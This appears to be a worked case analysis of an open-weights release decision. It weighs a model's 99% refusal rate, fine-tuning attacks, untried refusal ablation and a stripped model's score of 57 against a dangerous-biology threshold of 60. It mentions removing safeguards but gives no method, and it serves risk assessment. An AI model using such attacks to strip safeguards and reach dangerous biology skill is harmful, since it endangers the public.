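- The model refused 1,980 of 2,000 harmful requests, or 99%.
- An outside team fine-tuned it for up to 1,000 steps. No copy that stayed useful scored above 0.2 for harmfulness, but the team didn't try refusal ablation.
- After the developer removed the safeguards and trained the model for harm, it scored 57 on a test of dangerous biology skills. The developer considers 60 dangerous, and the score has a margin of error of 4 points.
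- The strongest open-weight rival scored 55 after the same treatment, with the same margin of error.

The table shows what each rule would recommend.

| Rule | Recommendation | Result that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the safeguards | Don't publish yet, because 57 is too close to 60 | A clearly lower score, for instance after filtering the training data |
| Credit added cost | Publish only if refusal ablation also fails | A cheap attack that works |
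| Judge the added danger | Publish, because the rival is almost as capable | Evidence that the new model is much easier to run or adapt |
| Weigh the benefits | Publish if honest users gain enough that the rival can't offer | Evidence that a hosted version would serve most of them |

The 99% refusal rate doesn't decide any of these cases. The recommendations would be the same if the rate were 95% or 99.9%.

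The stripped model's score of 57 is below the threshold of 60, but not by a safe margin. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 7% chance that the true score is 60 or more. If better tools later add three points, that chance rises to 50%. A developer who ignores the safeguards when making a release decision therefore needs to set its safety margin in advance, or it will be tempted to treat 57 as a pass.

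The new model leads its rival by two points, but the margin of error for the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 6 points, so it might be anywhere from 4 points weaker to 8 points stronger. A developer who considers only the added danger can call the increase negligible, but the next developer may then compare its model with a baseline of 57.

The strict and marginal rules disagree most when somebody else has already released a dangerous model. If the rival scored 45, both rules would count against publishing, since the new model would be near the threshold and far ahead of anything available. If the rival scored 63, the strict rule would still count against publishing, but the marginal rule would clearly allow it. Withholding the new model would then give little protection, and the case for publishing would depend on whether it offers benefits that the rival doesn't.

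With the rival at 55, the developer has good reason to wait. It can offer the model as a hosted service while the outside team tries refusal ablation and repeats the harmful training with better tools. If ablation works, the tamper-resistance result no longer supports publication, and the decision depends on the stripped model's score. If that score stays near 57, the developer could remove more of the dangerous biology from the training data and train a new version, or keep the current one hosted. It can still publish the weights later if the evidence improves.
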